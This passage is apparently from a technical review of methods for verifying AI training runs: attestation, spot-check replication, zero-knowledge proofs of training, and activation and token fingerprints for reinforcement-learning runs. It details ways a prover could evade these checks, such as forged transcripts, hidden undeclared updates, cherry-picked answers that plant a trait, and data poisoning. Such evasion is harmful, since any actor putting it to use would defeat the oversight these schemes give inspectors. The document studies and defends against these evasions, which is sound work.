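On a model with 100 million weights, random changes to the weights almost always led to rejection. The researchers also replaced, added or removed training sequences while the attestor checked 1 percent of updates. They report near-certain detection at every amount of tampering that earlier work had found sufficient to poison a model. This includes added data, which the memorization test from Choi and colleagues misses. They spread each attack evenly over the run, so the results don't cover a prover who concentrates the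 undeclared training in one or two updates.

Another test started from an honestly trained model and used an optimizer to try to change its answers to some chosen sequences while preserving its answers to others and keeping the fingerprint the same. One version allowed only changes that wouldn't affect the fingerprint in exact arithmetic. The fingerprint still detected every altered model that the paper reports. Rounding errors probably explain why it detected the restricted changes, and a more careful attacker might avoid those errors. For a released model, the record also contains an ordinary hash of all the weights as a second safeguard.

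The largest test used a model with 2.02 billion weights, split between two Nvidia H100 GPUs. Recording and checking increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Part of the extra work adds no time because the attestor copies data while the GPUs are waiting for each other. The measurements covered 100 million tokens, a small part of what a model of this size normally needs, and results from two GPUs are weak evidence about a run on tens of thousands.

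The verifier needs little computing power. It checks the signatures and the chain of records on one processor core, and confirms that the finished weights match an entry. It doesn't need to repeat any training, since the attestor has already done so on the prover's machine.

### Can a program keep a secret from the machine's owner?

The low overhead depends on trusting the attestor, even though it runs on the prover's own machine. A prover who extracted the attestor's secrets could sign an invented record or work out which updates the attestor would check. To prevent this, Liu and Sharma use white-box cryptography, which scrambles a program so that people who can read and run it still can't find the keys inside. They call it an engineering assumption that the prover can't forge, copy or modify the program.

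The evidence for this assumption is thin. The researchers gave an AI agent based on Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, a copy of the software and told it to produce a false record that would pass. It had not succeeded after eight hours, but that is weak evidence about what skilled engineers could do in several months. The researchers did not commission a professional security audit, and they don't claim exhaustive security. Part of the attestor also shares a Python process with the prover's code. The software checks its own functions for changes and blocks some risky operations, but the paper describes this protection as "best-effort".

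The formal proof allows for a safer design, in which the attestor runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine. This software produces a cryptographic proof that it ran a given program correctly, so the verifier no longer has to trust a hidden key. This design is slower, and the paper gives no timings for it. The overhead of 1.19 applies only to the obfuscated version.

Another option is to train the model on a machine that the prover doesn't control. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a prototype platform that takes a customer's data, model and settings, trains the model, and signs a record of what it used. Customers can't run their own code, which protects the record but limits them to a few approved types of training. The verifier has to trust the platform's operator, and a frontier developer would have to hand its model and data to an outsider.

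### Keeping checkpoints for one epoch at a time

*SciCheck*, by Nguyen and colleagues, stores full checkpoints, but most of them only briefly. A scientist experiments freely and then posts to a shared ledger a blueprint that fixes the data, architecture, settings and procedure for one training run. The ledger keeps every blueprint and its verdict, so a scientist can't quietly discard failed attempts.

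During training, the scientist saves a checkpoint at the start of each segment and the weights at its end. Segments are 50 steps long in the experiments. After each epoch, the scientist commits to that epoch's checkpoints with one Merkle root, then learns which segments the verifier has drawn and deletes the data saved for the others.

To delete checkpoints early, the scientist has to learn during the run which segments the verifier has drawn for testing. In the experiments, the verifier tests ten segments from 25 epochs, so once all ten have been drawn, the scientist knows that the rest won't be tested. The verifier could withhold the draws until the end, but then the scientist would have to store every checkpoint. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the verifier decide independently for each segment whether to test it, always with the same probability, so that the scientist can't predict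 later draws from earlier ones. Liu and Sharma's attestor already does this for single updates.

#### What statistics can detect

The verifier also trains a reference model under the same blueprint, on its own share of the data. The verifier and the scientist each record at least 15 statistics per step, such as the size of the gradient. A program trained on the verifier's statistics then checks the scientist's for anomalies.

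The most useful statistic measures how far the entries of a gradient agree in direction. If ḡ is their mean and σ their standard deviation, it is

η = ḡ² / (ḡ² + σ²)

Suppose someone sabotages training by reversing the sign of a random share s of the entries. The entries keep their sizes, but their mean shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2s, so η shrinks by (1 − 2s)². Reversing 10 percent of them leaves 64 percent of the original η, and reversing 30 percent leaves 16 percent. The verifier rejects a run if its average η is below 40 percent of the verifier's own average. In theory, this catches the attack once s exceeds 14 to 18 percent, depending on the network.

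None of the three anomaly detectors did much better than chance at telling honest runs from runs where the scientist stopped training early and filled in the record with slightly altered statistics from earlier steps. Because scientists report their own statistics, a dishonest one could also copy them from a separate honest run. Repeating segments of the training is the only part of the scheme that tests whether the computation took place.

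#### Results

The main experiment covered 1,620 runs of three kinds of small network. The F1 score combines the share of cheating runs that the verifier caught with the share of its rejections that were justified, and 1 is perfect:

| Network | F1 | Honest runs rejected | Accepted with 10 percent of the run invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron, particle-physics data | 0.966 | 0% | 38% |
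| Convolutional network, photos of cats and dogs | 0.906 | 4.4% | 47% |
| Autoencoder, handwritten digits | 0.976 | 0% | 31% |

The verifier rejected every run with reversed gradients or corrupted training data, because those attacks affect the whole run and repeating any segment exposes them. When the scientist had fabricated a tenth of the run, the acceptance rates were roughly in line with the 35 percent that the formula for random spot checks gives for ten draws. With 29 draws, the formula gives an acceptance rate below 5 percent.

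One convolutional run passed even though the verifier checked a segment that was partly invented. The scientist had computed only 35 of the segment's 50 steps, but the error, measured relative to the distance the weights moved, was 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65. The tolerance for these networks ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 because the GPU's results varied between repeats, and a value as high as 0.84 would make forgery much easier.

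A larger gap is that the protocol doesn't require each segment to start where the previous one ended, or the last one to end at the submitted model. A scientist could therefore commit to an honest run and submit a different model. Comparing the hashes at these points would prevent this, but the researchers have not implemented that check or the ledger. They also did not test forgers who design their logs to pass the repeat.

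### How the two schemes compare

| | Liu and Sharma | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the prover logs | Fingerprints and data hashes for every update | One Merkle root per epoch, statistics for every step |
| What the check repeats | About 1 percent of single updates, on the prover's machine | Ten segments of 50 steps, on the verifier's machine |
| Whom or what to trust | An obfuscated program | The verifying scientist |
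| Main cost | Up to 19 percent more training time for the prover | 1.5 to 2.3 times a full training run for the verifier |
| Largest model tested | 2.02 billion weights | 500,000 weights |

Liu and Sharma's scheme gives stronger evidence than *SciCheck* that no other data went into a model. Its record lists the data for every update up to the finished weights, so a verifier can search it for a forbidden text. But if the prover hid that text in a single false update, the search will miss it, and the attestor probably won't have checked that update. In *SciCheck*, data from outside the blueprint should make a segment fail when it is rerun, although the researchers tested this only with corrupted versions of permitted data. Until the protocol links the segments to the submitted model, a successful check can't establish what data that model was trained on.

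Both groups wanted to make machine learning research more reproducible. A researcher who fakes a result usually has limited time and money, and might gain a publication. A state, however, could assign a team to reverse-engineer the obfuscated program, and one success might let it forge records until the verifier replaced the program. *SciCheck* would require a state to give its training recipe and data to a rival, which would then use them to train its own model. An attestor would probably be safer in the signed firmware that Shavit proposes for training chips than in an ordinary program, but the state would still have physical access to the chips.

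## Can cryptography replace repeating the run?

A zero-knowledge proof of training shows that a prover's committed weights result from training on its committed data. The prover computes the proof in its own data center, and the verifier checks it without repeating any training or seeing the weights or the data. A state would not have to give its data to a rival, and the verifier would not have to trust a program on the prover's machine. If developers could produce such proofs for large models, inspectors would not need a neutral cluster to rerun segments.

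### What the proof guarantees

*ZKBoost* (2026), a scheme for models built from decision trees, requires strict forms of completeness and soundness, as well as zero knowledge. Completeness means the verifier always accepts an honest proof. Soundness means a prover whose proof passes must know a dataset and a model that the training algorithm produces from it. Zero knowledge means the proof reveals nothing about the dataset or the model beyond their commitments.

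This is much stronger than a spot check because the proof covers every step. A secret batch after step 437 would break the chain of equations, even if it barely changed the weights. A tiny chance of error remains, which Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) put at roughly 2^−127 for *zkLLMPoT*, their recent protocol for language models.

However, soundness guarantees only that the arithmetic is correct, not that the prover actually trained on the committed data. In the two-weight network, the batches x = 1, y = 6 and x = 2, y = 6 produce the same update. A prover who trained on one could commit to the other afterwards and give a valid proof. An inspector with access to the data might notice that the second batch looks odd, but a zero-knowledge proof would hide it. The prover therefore has to commit to the data before training, or the proof has to include a rule such as Choi and colleagues' seed,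 which ties the order of the examples to their content.

The proof also exposes the training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the verification algorithm essentially contains the procedure, which is often a trade secret. But the prover can still answer questions about the hidden data by computing the answer privately and proving the computation was correct. For example, it could prove that a search of its dataset for a list of forbidden documents found none.

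### Turning a gradient step into equations

Most proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime p, so results wrap around to zero at p. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, p is about 2^255. The prover converts each weight to a fixed-point number by multiplying it by a public scale and rounding. With a scale of 100, a weight of 1.25 becomes 125, and −1.25 becomes p − 125.

Multiplying two such numbers also multiplies their scales. For 1.25 × 0.40, the prover computes 125 × 40 = 5,000, which stands for 0.5 at a scale of 10,000. To return to a scale of 100, it divides by 100 and gets 50. It must also prove that the remainder it dropped is between 0 and 99, since otherwise it could choose any rounded result it wanted.

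Matrix multiplication makes up most of a gradient step. The forward pass multiplies inputs by weights, and the backward pass multiplies errors by inputs to obtain the gradients. The simplest update rule subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights, which is easy to check. Exponentials and similar functions have no simple equation modulo p, so the prover and verifier use a public table of inputs and outputs. The prover shows that every pair it used appears in the table.

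### Checking a matrix product

The sum-check protocol, which dates from the early 1990s, lets a verifier check a matrix product without multiplying the matrices. Suppose the prover has committed to a matrix X with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and a matrix W with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover claims that their product Y has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

If we number the rows and columns from 0, the following formula gives the entry of Y in row u and column v:

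Y(u, v) = (1 − u)(1 − v) · 19 + (1 − u)v · 22 + u(1 − v) · 43 + uv · 50

The formula also accepts values other than 0 and 1, and then blends all four entries into one number. The same construction gives X(u, t) and W(t, v). The verifier draws u = 2 and v = 3 at random and gets Y(2, 3) = 38 − 66 − 172 + 300 = 100. If Y really is the product, this must equal X(2, 0) · W(0, 3) + X(2, 1) · W(1, 3). The two sides check that as follows:

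1. The prover sends the polynomial g(t) = X(2, t) · W(t, 3), which is 40 + 18t + 2t².
2. The verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
3. The verifier draws t = 4 at random and computes g(4) = 144.
4. The prover opens X(2, 4) = 9 and W(4, 3) = 16 from its commitments, and the verifier confirms that 9 × 16 = 144.

Suppose the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50 in the last entry. Then Y(2, 3) would be 106, and the prover would need a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106, such as 40 + 18t + 8t². At t = 4 this polynomial gives 240, but the committed matrices still give 144. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at two values of t at most, so a cheating prover has practically no chance of passing when the verifier can choose among 2^255 values.

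Checking the product of two matrices, each with 4,096 rows and columns, takes twelve such rounds. The prover still has to compute the product, which takes about 69 billion multiplications in the usual way, but its extra work for the sum-check grows only with the number of entries, about 34 million in the two matrices.

The opened value of W comes from the weights, which the prover has committed to. The value of X comes from the previous layer's output, so the prover justifies it with another sum-check and continues layer by layer back to the training data. The full protocol masks the messages with random numbers, because even blended values would leak some information.

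### From a thousand weights to millions

In 2023, Garg, Goel and colleagues formally defined the concept in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* and warned that general-purpose proof systems would be far too slow. Their protocol handled logistic regression, a single-layer classifier. When Liang and colleagues ran the code on a model with about 1,000 weights, committing took 3,690 seconds and proving took 600. The proof was 350 megabytes and took 30 seconds to verify.

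*zkDL* (2023) extended the approach to deep networks. It uses a special method for ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, and proves the layers in parallel. According to a notice from the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2023), proving one training step of a network with 16 layers and 200 million weights takes less than a minute and produces a proof smaller than 20 kilobytes. Over a run of 78,000 steps, the proofs would total up to 1.6 gigabytes, and the verifier would have to check each one.

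Recursion solves this. After each step, the prover produces a new proof that covers that step and shows that the previous proof was valid, so the verifier needs only the last one. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, used this method in a system called Kaizen. They tested it on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, using batches of 16 images. The proof was 1.63 megabytes long and took 130 milliseconds to verify, however many steps it covered. The prover needed 15 minutes per step, which was 24 times faster than general-purpose recursive proofs. At that speed, 78,000 steps would take more than two years.

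*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies step-by-step proofs to language models by limiting which weights training may change. According to its security argument, a prover can't use data outside the agreed policy, skip or reorder updates, or change the settings, though this holds only within a tolerance for rounding and approximation. The proof doesn't show how the original model was trained before fine-tuning.

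### Proving the result instead of the path

A proof of every step gets longer to produce as training gets longer. Researchers proposed an alternative called optimum vicinity in 2025, in which the prover shows that its finished weights lie close to the best possible ones for the committed data. This works for convex problems, where the loss is shaped like a single bowl. If the bowl curves upward at a rate of at least μ in every direction, the distance from weights W to the optimum W\* is limited by the gradient at W:

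‖W − W\*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(W)‖ / μ

With a gradient of length 0.001 and μ = 0.1, the weights are at most 0.01 from the optimum. The prover needs to prove only one gradient computation over the dataset, however many steps training took. The bound also limits a prover that trains with many random seeds and submits the result it prefers, because every acceptable result must be near the same point.

A deep network's loss has many low points, and the formula doesn't determine which one training should have reached. Developers of large models also tend to stop before the gradient reaches zero. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) likewise certifies a claim about a finished model relative to a committed dataset, without trusting the prover to have followed particular training steps.

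#### What zkLLMPoT proves

Liang and colleagues' protocol works with much larger models, but drops the training data from the claim as well. The name stands for zero-knowledge proof of training, although the protocol proves only how well a finished model performs on a test:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the average loss on a text, and a range of acceptable values.
2. The trainer commits to the model's weights.
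3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the model on them, reports the result, and proves that the committed weights produce it.

The order matters because a trainer who knew the texts in advance could train the model on them. The proof covers a single forward pass, with no gradients or updates, so it takes the same time whether training took a thousand steps or a million.

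For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, proving takes an estimated 41 to 59 seconds on one Nvidia A100, an older data-center GPU. The proofs are 17 to 20 mebibytes and take less than half a second to verify. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving takes 131 seconds. Committing to the weights takes about two more minutes per billion weights, but the trainer does this only once per model.

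These figures are sums of separate measurements, not timings of complete proofs. The researchers timed each type of operation on artificial numbers with the dimensions of real models, interpolated some costs, and added up the results, so any operation they left out is missing from the totals. The proof also covers a rounded, whole-number copy of the weights, and showing that this copy behaves like the model in use requires a separate argument.

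A thief could pass this test with a stolen model, and a developer could pass it after training on forbidden data. An optional version shows that a model performs better than an earlier committed one, but not that it was trained from that earlier model. Liang and colleagues state that the protocol does not cover the training path. It is therefore neither a proof-of-learning nor a proof-of-training-data.

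Cryptographic proofs could still help enforce the rules Shavit considered for dangerous capabilities. A developer could prove a model's score on an inspector's questions without handing over the weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the answers to a thousand questions would take about 36 hours on one A100, at 131 seconds each. The inspector would also need assurance that the committed model is the one the developer uses, and that the developer has not trained it to do badly on such questions.

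### Exact proofs and rounded computation

Large models train in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds constantly, while a typical proof system checks fixed-point arithmetic exactly. A developer could train in fixed point, or prove every floating-point rounding, though that would add work. If it trained normally and then proved a fixed-point version of the same run, the weights in the two runs would drift apart, as they do when a run is repeated on different hardware. The proof would end at weights that the real run never produced, so they would not match a weight snapshot logged during that run.

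Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, look for proofs in which both the prover and the verifier may round. Their verifier accepts an honest prover whose claimed output is within Δ0 of the exact result, and almost always rejects an output further away than a larger limit, Δ. There is no guarantee for outputs in between.

Simply adding a tolerance to the sum-check would make it insecure. In the matrix example, the false polynomial differs from the true one by 6t². With exact arithmetic, the verifier rejects any difference. But if it accepts errors of up to 0.1 and draws t = 0.1, the difference is only 0.06, so it accepts the false claim. A dishonest prover could shrink its error a little each round without ever giving a correct answer.

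Bitan and colleagues earlier controlled this for the sum-check alone. Das and colleagues extend that work to whole computations built from additions and multiplications. Their verifier draws its random values from the complex numbers of size one. Then t² also has size one, so the error in the example stays at 6. They also set the tolerances in reverse order, starting with the final check on the input, so that a large error in the output stays above the limit at every stage.

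The result is a set of theorems, with no timings for neural networks. The precision that the proof guarantees is enough grows roughly in proportion to the number of consecutive operations, and a complete training run has an enormous number of them. In the zero-knowledge version, the amount of communication also grows nearly in proportion to the length of the hidden input, which would include the training data.

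Rounding errors build up over a whole run, so the method would have to compare one step or a short segment at a time. A forger could then try to keep each discrepancy within the allowed error, as with proof-of-learning.

### How far away is a frontier run?

No one has published a proof of training for a run anywhere near the frontier, but the existing timings allow a rough estimate. The following arithmetic uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4:

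| | Kaizen | zkLLMPoT |
|---|---|---|
| What the prover proves | A full training step on 16 images | A forward pass on 512 tokens |
| FLOP in the original computation | 1.5 × 10^10 | 1.3 × 10^13 |
| Proving time | 900 seconds | 131 seconds |
| FLOP proved per second | 1.6 × 10^7 | 1.0 × 10^11 |
| Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP on one test machine | 1 trillion years | 160 million years |

The count for Kaizen assumes CIFAR-10-sized images, and the count for zkLLMPoT assumes two FLOP per weight per token for a model with 13 billion weights. The second column is optimistic because it assumes that gradients are as quick to prove as a forward pass and that recursion and the optimizer add no proving time.

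At full speed, an A100 performs about 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so training would take about 51,000 A100-years. Proving would therefore take roughly 3,000 times as much computing time as training. If an H100 equals three A100s, proving would occupy the world's early-2026 stock of 15 million H100-equivalents for three to four years. The overhead would have to fall by a factor of 300,000 to reach the 1 percent that Shavit thought developers would readily accept.

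The prover could instead prove only about 300 randomly chosen steps, enough for a 95 percent chance of exposing a run in which 1 percent of the steps are false. With current cryptography, proving 300 steps of a 100,000-step run would still take nine times as much computation as the entire training run. Repeating them on a neutral cluster that both sides trust would take 0.3 percent of the run's computation.

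### What even a perfect proof leaves open

Even a perfect proof, like a perfect transcript, covers only the declared run, so inspectors would still need logging chips to find undeclared runs. Faster proofs would let owners account for every logged snapshot without revealing their models, provided the proofs covered the arithmetic the chips actually used.

The proof also doesn't show that the training data is accurate. A commitment fixes the contents of a file, but a developer can commit to a false medical record or a mislabelled image as easily as to a correct one. Digital signatures can help establish where data came from. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that confirm that a program fetched its data from a particular website, but notes that they can't confirm that the website's information was correct.

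Some rules also depend on human judgment, such as whether a document would help somebody build a weapon. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove that claims which depend on outside answers can't in general have zero-knowledge proofs, even if the verifier does a lot of work. Such proofs become possible if whoever gives the answers signs them. An expert could review the training documents and sign each verdict, and the developer could then prove that it trained only on approved documents. But the expert would have to see the documents, and both sides would have to trust them to sign only honest verdicts.

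## Can a run be checked when its data is generated along the way?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on answers that the model writes during the run. The model answers a prompt, such as a maths problem, and either a program checks the result or another neural network, called a reward model, rates the answer. An update then makes highly rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and the update depends on how each rating compares with the group's average. If one of four answers is correct and gets 1 while the others get 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below. The updated model writes the next answers, so most of the training data doesn't exist when the run begins.

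### Why earlier commitments fail

Shavit and Choi and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their safeguards don't cover data generated during training. A prover can't log the hash of answers that haven't been written yet. Nor can the prover compute the seed for the starting weights from the full dataset, because training has to start before most of that dataset exists.

Choi and colleagues' partial remedy, a new seed for each batch of incoming data, requires batches large enough to rule out guessing. Reinforcement learning can provide batches this large. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that collected 4,096 answers per round and used them in eight updates of 512 each. There are about 10^3,687 ways to divide the answers among the updates.

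However, the seed protects less than it did with a fixed dataset, where the prover had to choose the data without knowing which weights it would be used to update. When data is generated during the run, the prover knows the current weights as it assembles each batch, and eight small updates barely change them. A training example designed to push the weights in a certain direction would probably work in any of the eight updates.

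The prover can also influence which answers enter the batch. Suppose half of the model's answers to a prompt are correct, and 1 percent of both the correct and the wrong answers show a forbidden trait. The prover has the model write 1,600 answers and reports only the eight correct ones with the trait and eight wrong ones without it. The model did write every reported answer, and the seed matches the batch, but the update trains the model to show the trait.

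To prevent this, the prover could commit to the procedure that generates the data by fixing the prompts, the sampling method, the scorer and a rule for random seeds before the run. Each model version should then produce one particular set of answers. The seeds must follow from the rule, because a prover who could choose them would try 1,600 seeds and keep the best 16 answers.

### What the transcript must add

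For each answer, the training transcript would need to include:

- the prompt, and the rule that selected it
- the version of the model that wrote the answer
- the random seed and the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words
- the scorer, its settings and the rating it gave

Recording the model version is complicated because developers often let the model write new answers while training continues on older ones, which keeps all their chips busy. In INTELLECT-2, the answers came from weights at least two steps old. In *RollVerify* (2026), the system pauses unfinished answers once it has enough answers for an update, and the updated model then continues them. One answer can therefore contain passages from several versions, and the transcript has to record where each begins.

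The transcript must also include discarded answers. If all answers to a prompt get the same rating, GRPO learns nothing from them, so Jaghouar and colleagues dropped such groups and kept sampling. This is good practice, but without a record of the discarded answers, a verifier couldn't distinguish this filtering from the selection trick above.

Storing every version of the weights would also take a lot of space. One copy of INTELLECT-2's weights is 62 gigabytes, so a thousand versions would take 62 terabytes. A verifier could instead recreate the versions between two checkpoints by repeating the updates.

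### Checking an answer without rewriting it

Having the same model answer a prompt again is an unreliable check, because rounding differences can change the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model answered one prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most likely token. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can change, and so can its rating.

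A verifier can avoid this by feeding the reported answer through the model. The model computes its next-token probabilities at every position from the reported text, so an early difference doesn't change the text that follows. This is also faster, because the model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once but has to write new ones one at a time. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput gain at three to five times.

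#### TOPLOC

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the party that runs the model save a fingerprint of its activations. Every 32 tokens, the program finds the 128 largest values in the model's last layer of activations, since large values vary less between chips than small ones. It then computes a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, each a position and its value, and stores the coefficients. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space needed for those tokens' activations.

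The verifier recomputes the activations and compares them with the fingerprint. The computer stores each activation as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a series of digits. The check allows up to 38 of the 128 exponents to differ and tolerates small differences in the digits of the rest. In the experiments, honest repeats on different GPUs and with different software had at most 28 mismatches. A hidden instruction added to the prompt caused at least 67, and a different model at least 125. The method made no errors in these tests.

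Ong and colleagues say that smaller changes to a model, such as slight updates from fine-tuning, are harder to detect. Successive versions of a model in reinforcement learning also differ by slight updates. The fingerprint may therefore confirm that roughly the right model processed the text without showing which version did.

### Untrusted contributors in INTELLECT-2

Jaghouar and colleagues used TOPLOC to train a model with 32 billion weights on maths and programming problems. Volunteers around the world wrote the answers on their own machines, while a trusted cluster did the training and trusted validators checked the submissions. A volunteer might try to save computation by using a smaller model, stopping early or picking easy problems, so the validators ran several checks:

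- **Model.** The TOPLOC fingerprint had to match the declared weights.
- **Sampling.** If a small model writes the text and the large one only computes the fingerprint, the large model will find many of the tokens unlikely. The validators looked for this pattern.
- **Length.** An answer had to reach the maximum length or end with a stop token to which the model gave a probability above 10 percent.
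- **Prompts.** A seed based on the volunteer's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions determined which problems the volunteer had to answer.

Computing the fingerprints slowed the volunteers' machines by about 1 percent. The validators checked a random subset of the submissions, usually within a minute, and the system penalized and expelled volunteers whose files failed.

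The ratings had weaker protection. The volunteers' machines also ran the tests that scored the programming answers, and the only check the report describes for ratings is that they fall within set limits. This would not catch a volunteer who marks a wrong answer as correct. A validator could catch this by rerunning the tests.

*Hail to the Thief* (2025) studied the damage bad answers can do when participants train their own models on shared answers. Within 20 rounds, an attacker who contributed only text could get honest participants' models to reproduce the malicious content in over 60 percent of their answers. The proposed defences stopped up to 100 percent of the attacks, except those that waste computation with very long answers.

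### Can the verifier tell who wrote the text?

Activation fingerprints show that a model processed a text but not that it generated the text, because anyone can produce a text by other means and then run it through the model. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a text would get a perfect score. INTELLECT-2's sampling check helps detect clumsy substitutes, but many different answers would look plausible.

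The paper's own method, Token-DiFR, uses the random seed to narrow down which token the program should have chosen. Many programs choose the next token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. Suppose the model gives "yes" a score of 2.0 and "no" a score of 1.5, and the seed produces random numbers of 0.3 and 1.1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so the program must write "no". If the answer contains "yes" instead, the verifier records the gap of 0.3 between the totals, which is more than rounding would normally cause. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

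In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly between honest parties that shared a seed. Where tokens differed, there were usually only two or three candidates. Token-DiFR, which requires the prover to send only the text, detected weights reduced to 4 bits within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). It detected a wrong seed after 100 to 500 tokens, but typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 to detect 8-bit storage of intermediate results.

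The largest model varied more between types of GPU. On mixed hardware, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Detection recovered when both sides used the same hardware and software.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations by random projection. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and needed 25 to 75 percent less data than existing fingerprints. In one difficult test with different GPUs, it matched TOPLOC's accuracy while sending 7.25 bytes per token instead of 32. Like TOPLOC, it can't show how the text was generated, so the researchers recommend combining it with Token-DiFR when the stakes are high.

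Exact repeatability would make these statistics unnecessary. *LLM-42* (2026) makes a model's output deterministic by checking tokens before releasing them and going back when it finds a mismatch. Another option is cryptographic proof, which *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extends to models of up to 70 billion weights by proving only sampled parts of the computation, so errors elsewhere can go undetected.

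### When the trainer is the suspect

INTELLECT-2's checks work because the volunteers don't control the trainer. The trainer publishes the weights with a checksum, sets the rule for choosing prompts and runs the validators. In a treaty inspection, the trainer is under suspicion. It could generate answers with an undeclared model, drop inconvenient ones, alter the scorer or train on extra data. Volunteers usually cheat to save computation, but the trainer may be willing to use extra computation to cheat.

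This difference weakens some defences. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), a provider must commit to a record of the model's internal features before the verifier asks about it. The commitment is meant to catch providers who use the declared model for audits but serve customers a different one. Every cheating strategy tested either failed or required running the declared model at nearly its normal speed. That should deter a company trying to save money, but a state could run both models.

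A verifier would therefore need to check the answers and the updates together. Suppose it tests the segment from W_400 to W_500 of the 1,000-step run, and each step trains on new answers generated with the latest weights. The verifier loads W_400 and confirms that the prompts and seeds for step 401 follow the rule. It passes a sample of the reported answers through the model, reruns the scorer on them and repeats the update. It uses the resulting weights to check step 402 in the same way, continues through step 500, and compares its final weights with W_500. Undeclared training data should cause a mismatch in that comparison, and answers from another model should fail the token test.

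Checking a sample of the answers can catch cheating that continues for long enough. If the verifier checks 5 percent of the answers and a trainer plants one in each of 100 steps, there is a 99.4 percent chance that at least one planted answer is tested. But the verifier's weights will drift slightly from the prover's during the segment, so the token test has to be more tolerant. None of the work above tests this combined procedure, although *OVIG* and similar schemes could be used to check the updates.

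The trainer can also choose between tokens that are nearly tied. If 2 percent of the tokens may differ, the trainer could deliberately choose about 200 tokens in an answer of 10,000, and each choice changes the text that follows. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a provider could hide a cheaper model by adjusting the temperature, but not whether a trainer could use near-ties to steer what the model learns.

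### Checking the scorer

A verifier can easily repeat INTELLECT-2's scoring, which compares maths answers with known solutions and runs tests on code. It must also know the scoring settings, such as the length penalty, because a different penalty would have produced a different model. The run subtracted 0.0003 from an answer's score for every token by which it missed its target length, so a correct answer that was 1,000 tokens too long scored 0.7 instead of 1.

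A reward model is harder to check if its owner wants to keep it secret. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) attaches a cryptographic proof to each rating, tying the rating to a committed reward model and a particular request. For reward models with 1 to 8 billion weights and texts of 128 to 1,024 tokens, producing a proof took 50 to 206 seconds and checking it took 2 to 5 seconds. Proving 4,096 ratings one after another would take about two to ten days, so a verifier could ask for proofs of only a small sample.

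The proof covers a rounded version of the reward model, which agreed with the original on 93.5 to 99 percent of comparisons between two answers. It doesn't cover the earlier step in which the program converts the text into numbers. A proof can also be valid when the reward model favours dangerous answers, so inspectors would still have to examine what the model rewards.

### How much of a run is affected?

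The gap grows with the share of a model's training computation that goes to reinforcement learning. If that share is half, commitments made in advance can cover only the other half. Even a small share can matter, because one rule Shavit considers would limit the capabilities of models trained with more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on writing code.

Computation is also harder to count in these runs because most of it may go into generating answers. In INTELLECT-2, generating answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as the updates, or 82 percent of the total, and much of it could run on consumer GPUs. Shavit's logging scheme covers only specialized data-center chips. If an evader moved all the generation to consumer hardware, the logging chips would perform only 18 percent of the computation, and inspectors would need to check about 5.5 times as many chips for the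 same chance of finding the run. Moving the generation would be difficult with a frontier model too large for consumer GPUs. Even so, a rule that counts total computation would have to include both generation and updates.

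## Which problems did the proposals leave unsolved, and where do they stand?

Shavit presented his 2023 design as a set of open problems that, if solved, would make large training runs verifiable. He expected to scale back the design's guarantees if some of the problems proved too hard. Choi and colleagues ended their paper with a similar list. The first three problems in the table below appear in both papers, the next eight come from Shavit, and the last four come from Choi and colleagues. "Limited setting" means that a method has worked in tests, but only with small models, few chips or cooperative parties.

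| Problem | Later work | State |
|---|---|---|
| Checking data that the model generates during training | Activation fingerprints, token checks with shared seeds | Solved in a limited setting |
| Keeping weights and data secret during checks | Zero-knowledge proofs, plans for neutral clusters | Partly solved |
| Checking a transcript without repeating much training | Records of every update | Solved in a limited setting |
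| Rejecting false transcripts from a prover who can afford to forge | Seeds computed from the data, memorization tests | Partly solved |
| Repeating training despite hardware noise | Rounding logs, fixed order of additions | Solved in a limited setting |
| Finding the weights in a chip's memory | On a 2025 list of research challenges | Open in 2025 |
| Telling training from other work | Classifiers that use chip readings or power draw | Solved in a limited setting |
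| Exempting some chips | Rules that cover only very large computing use | Avoided rather than solved |
| Proving that a chip took part only in a short run | Workload records might help | Untested idea |
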